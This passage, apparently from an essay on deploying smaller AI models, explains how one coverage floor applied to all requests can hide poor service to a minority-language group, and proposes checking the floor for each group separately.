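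The remaining drawback affects customers. A floor that applies to all requests together can hide a group that the smaller model serves badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers write in English and the small model handles 95% of their requests, while the other 100 write in another language and it handles only 60% of theirs. Overall coverage is 91.5%, which passes a 90% floor, even though the second group gets bad answers to 40% of its requests. A company could also keep its strong model for customers who pay more. There is little evidence on how often either happens. The first problem is easy to check by applying the floor to each group separately. If the small model fails for one group, the large model's extra ability was never surplus for those customers.
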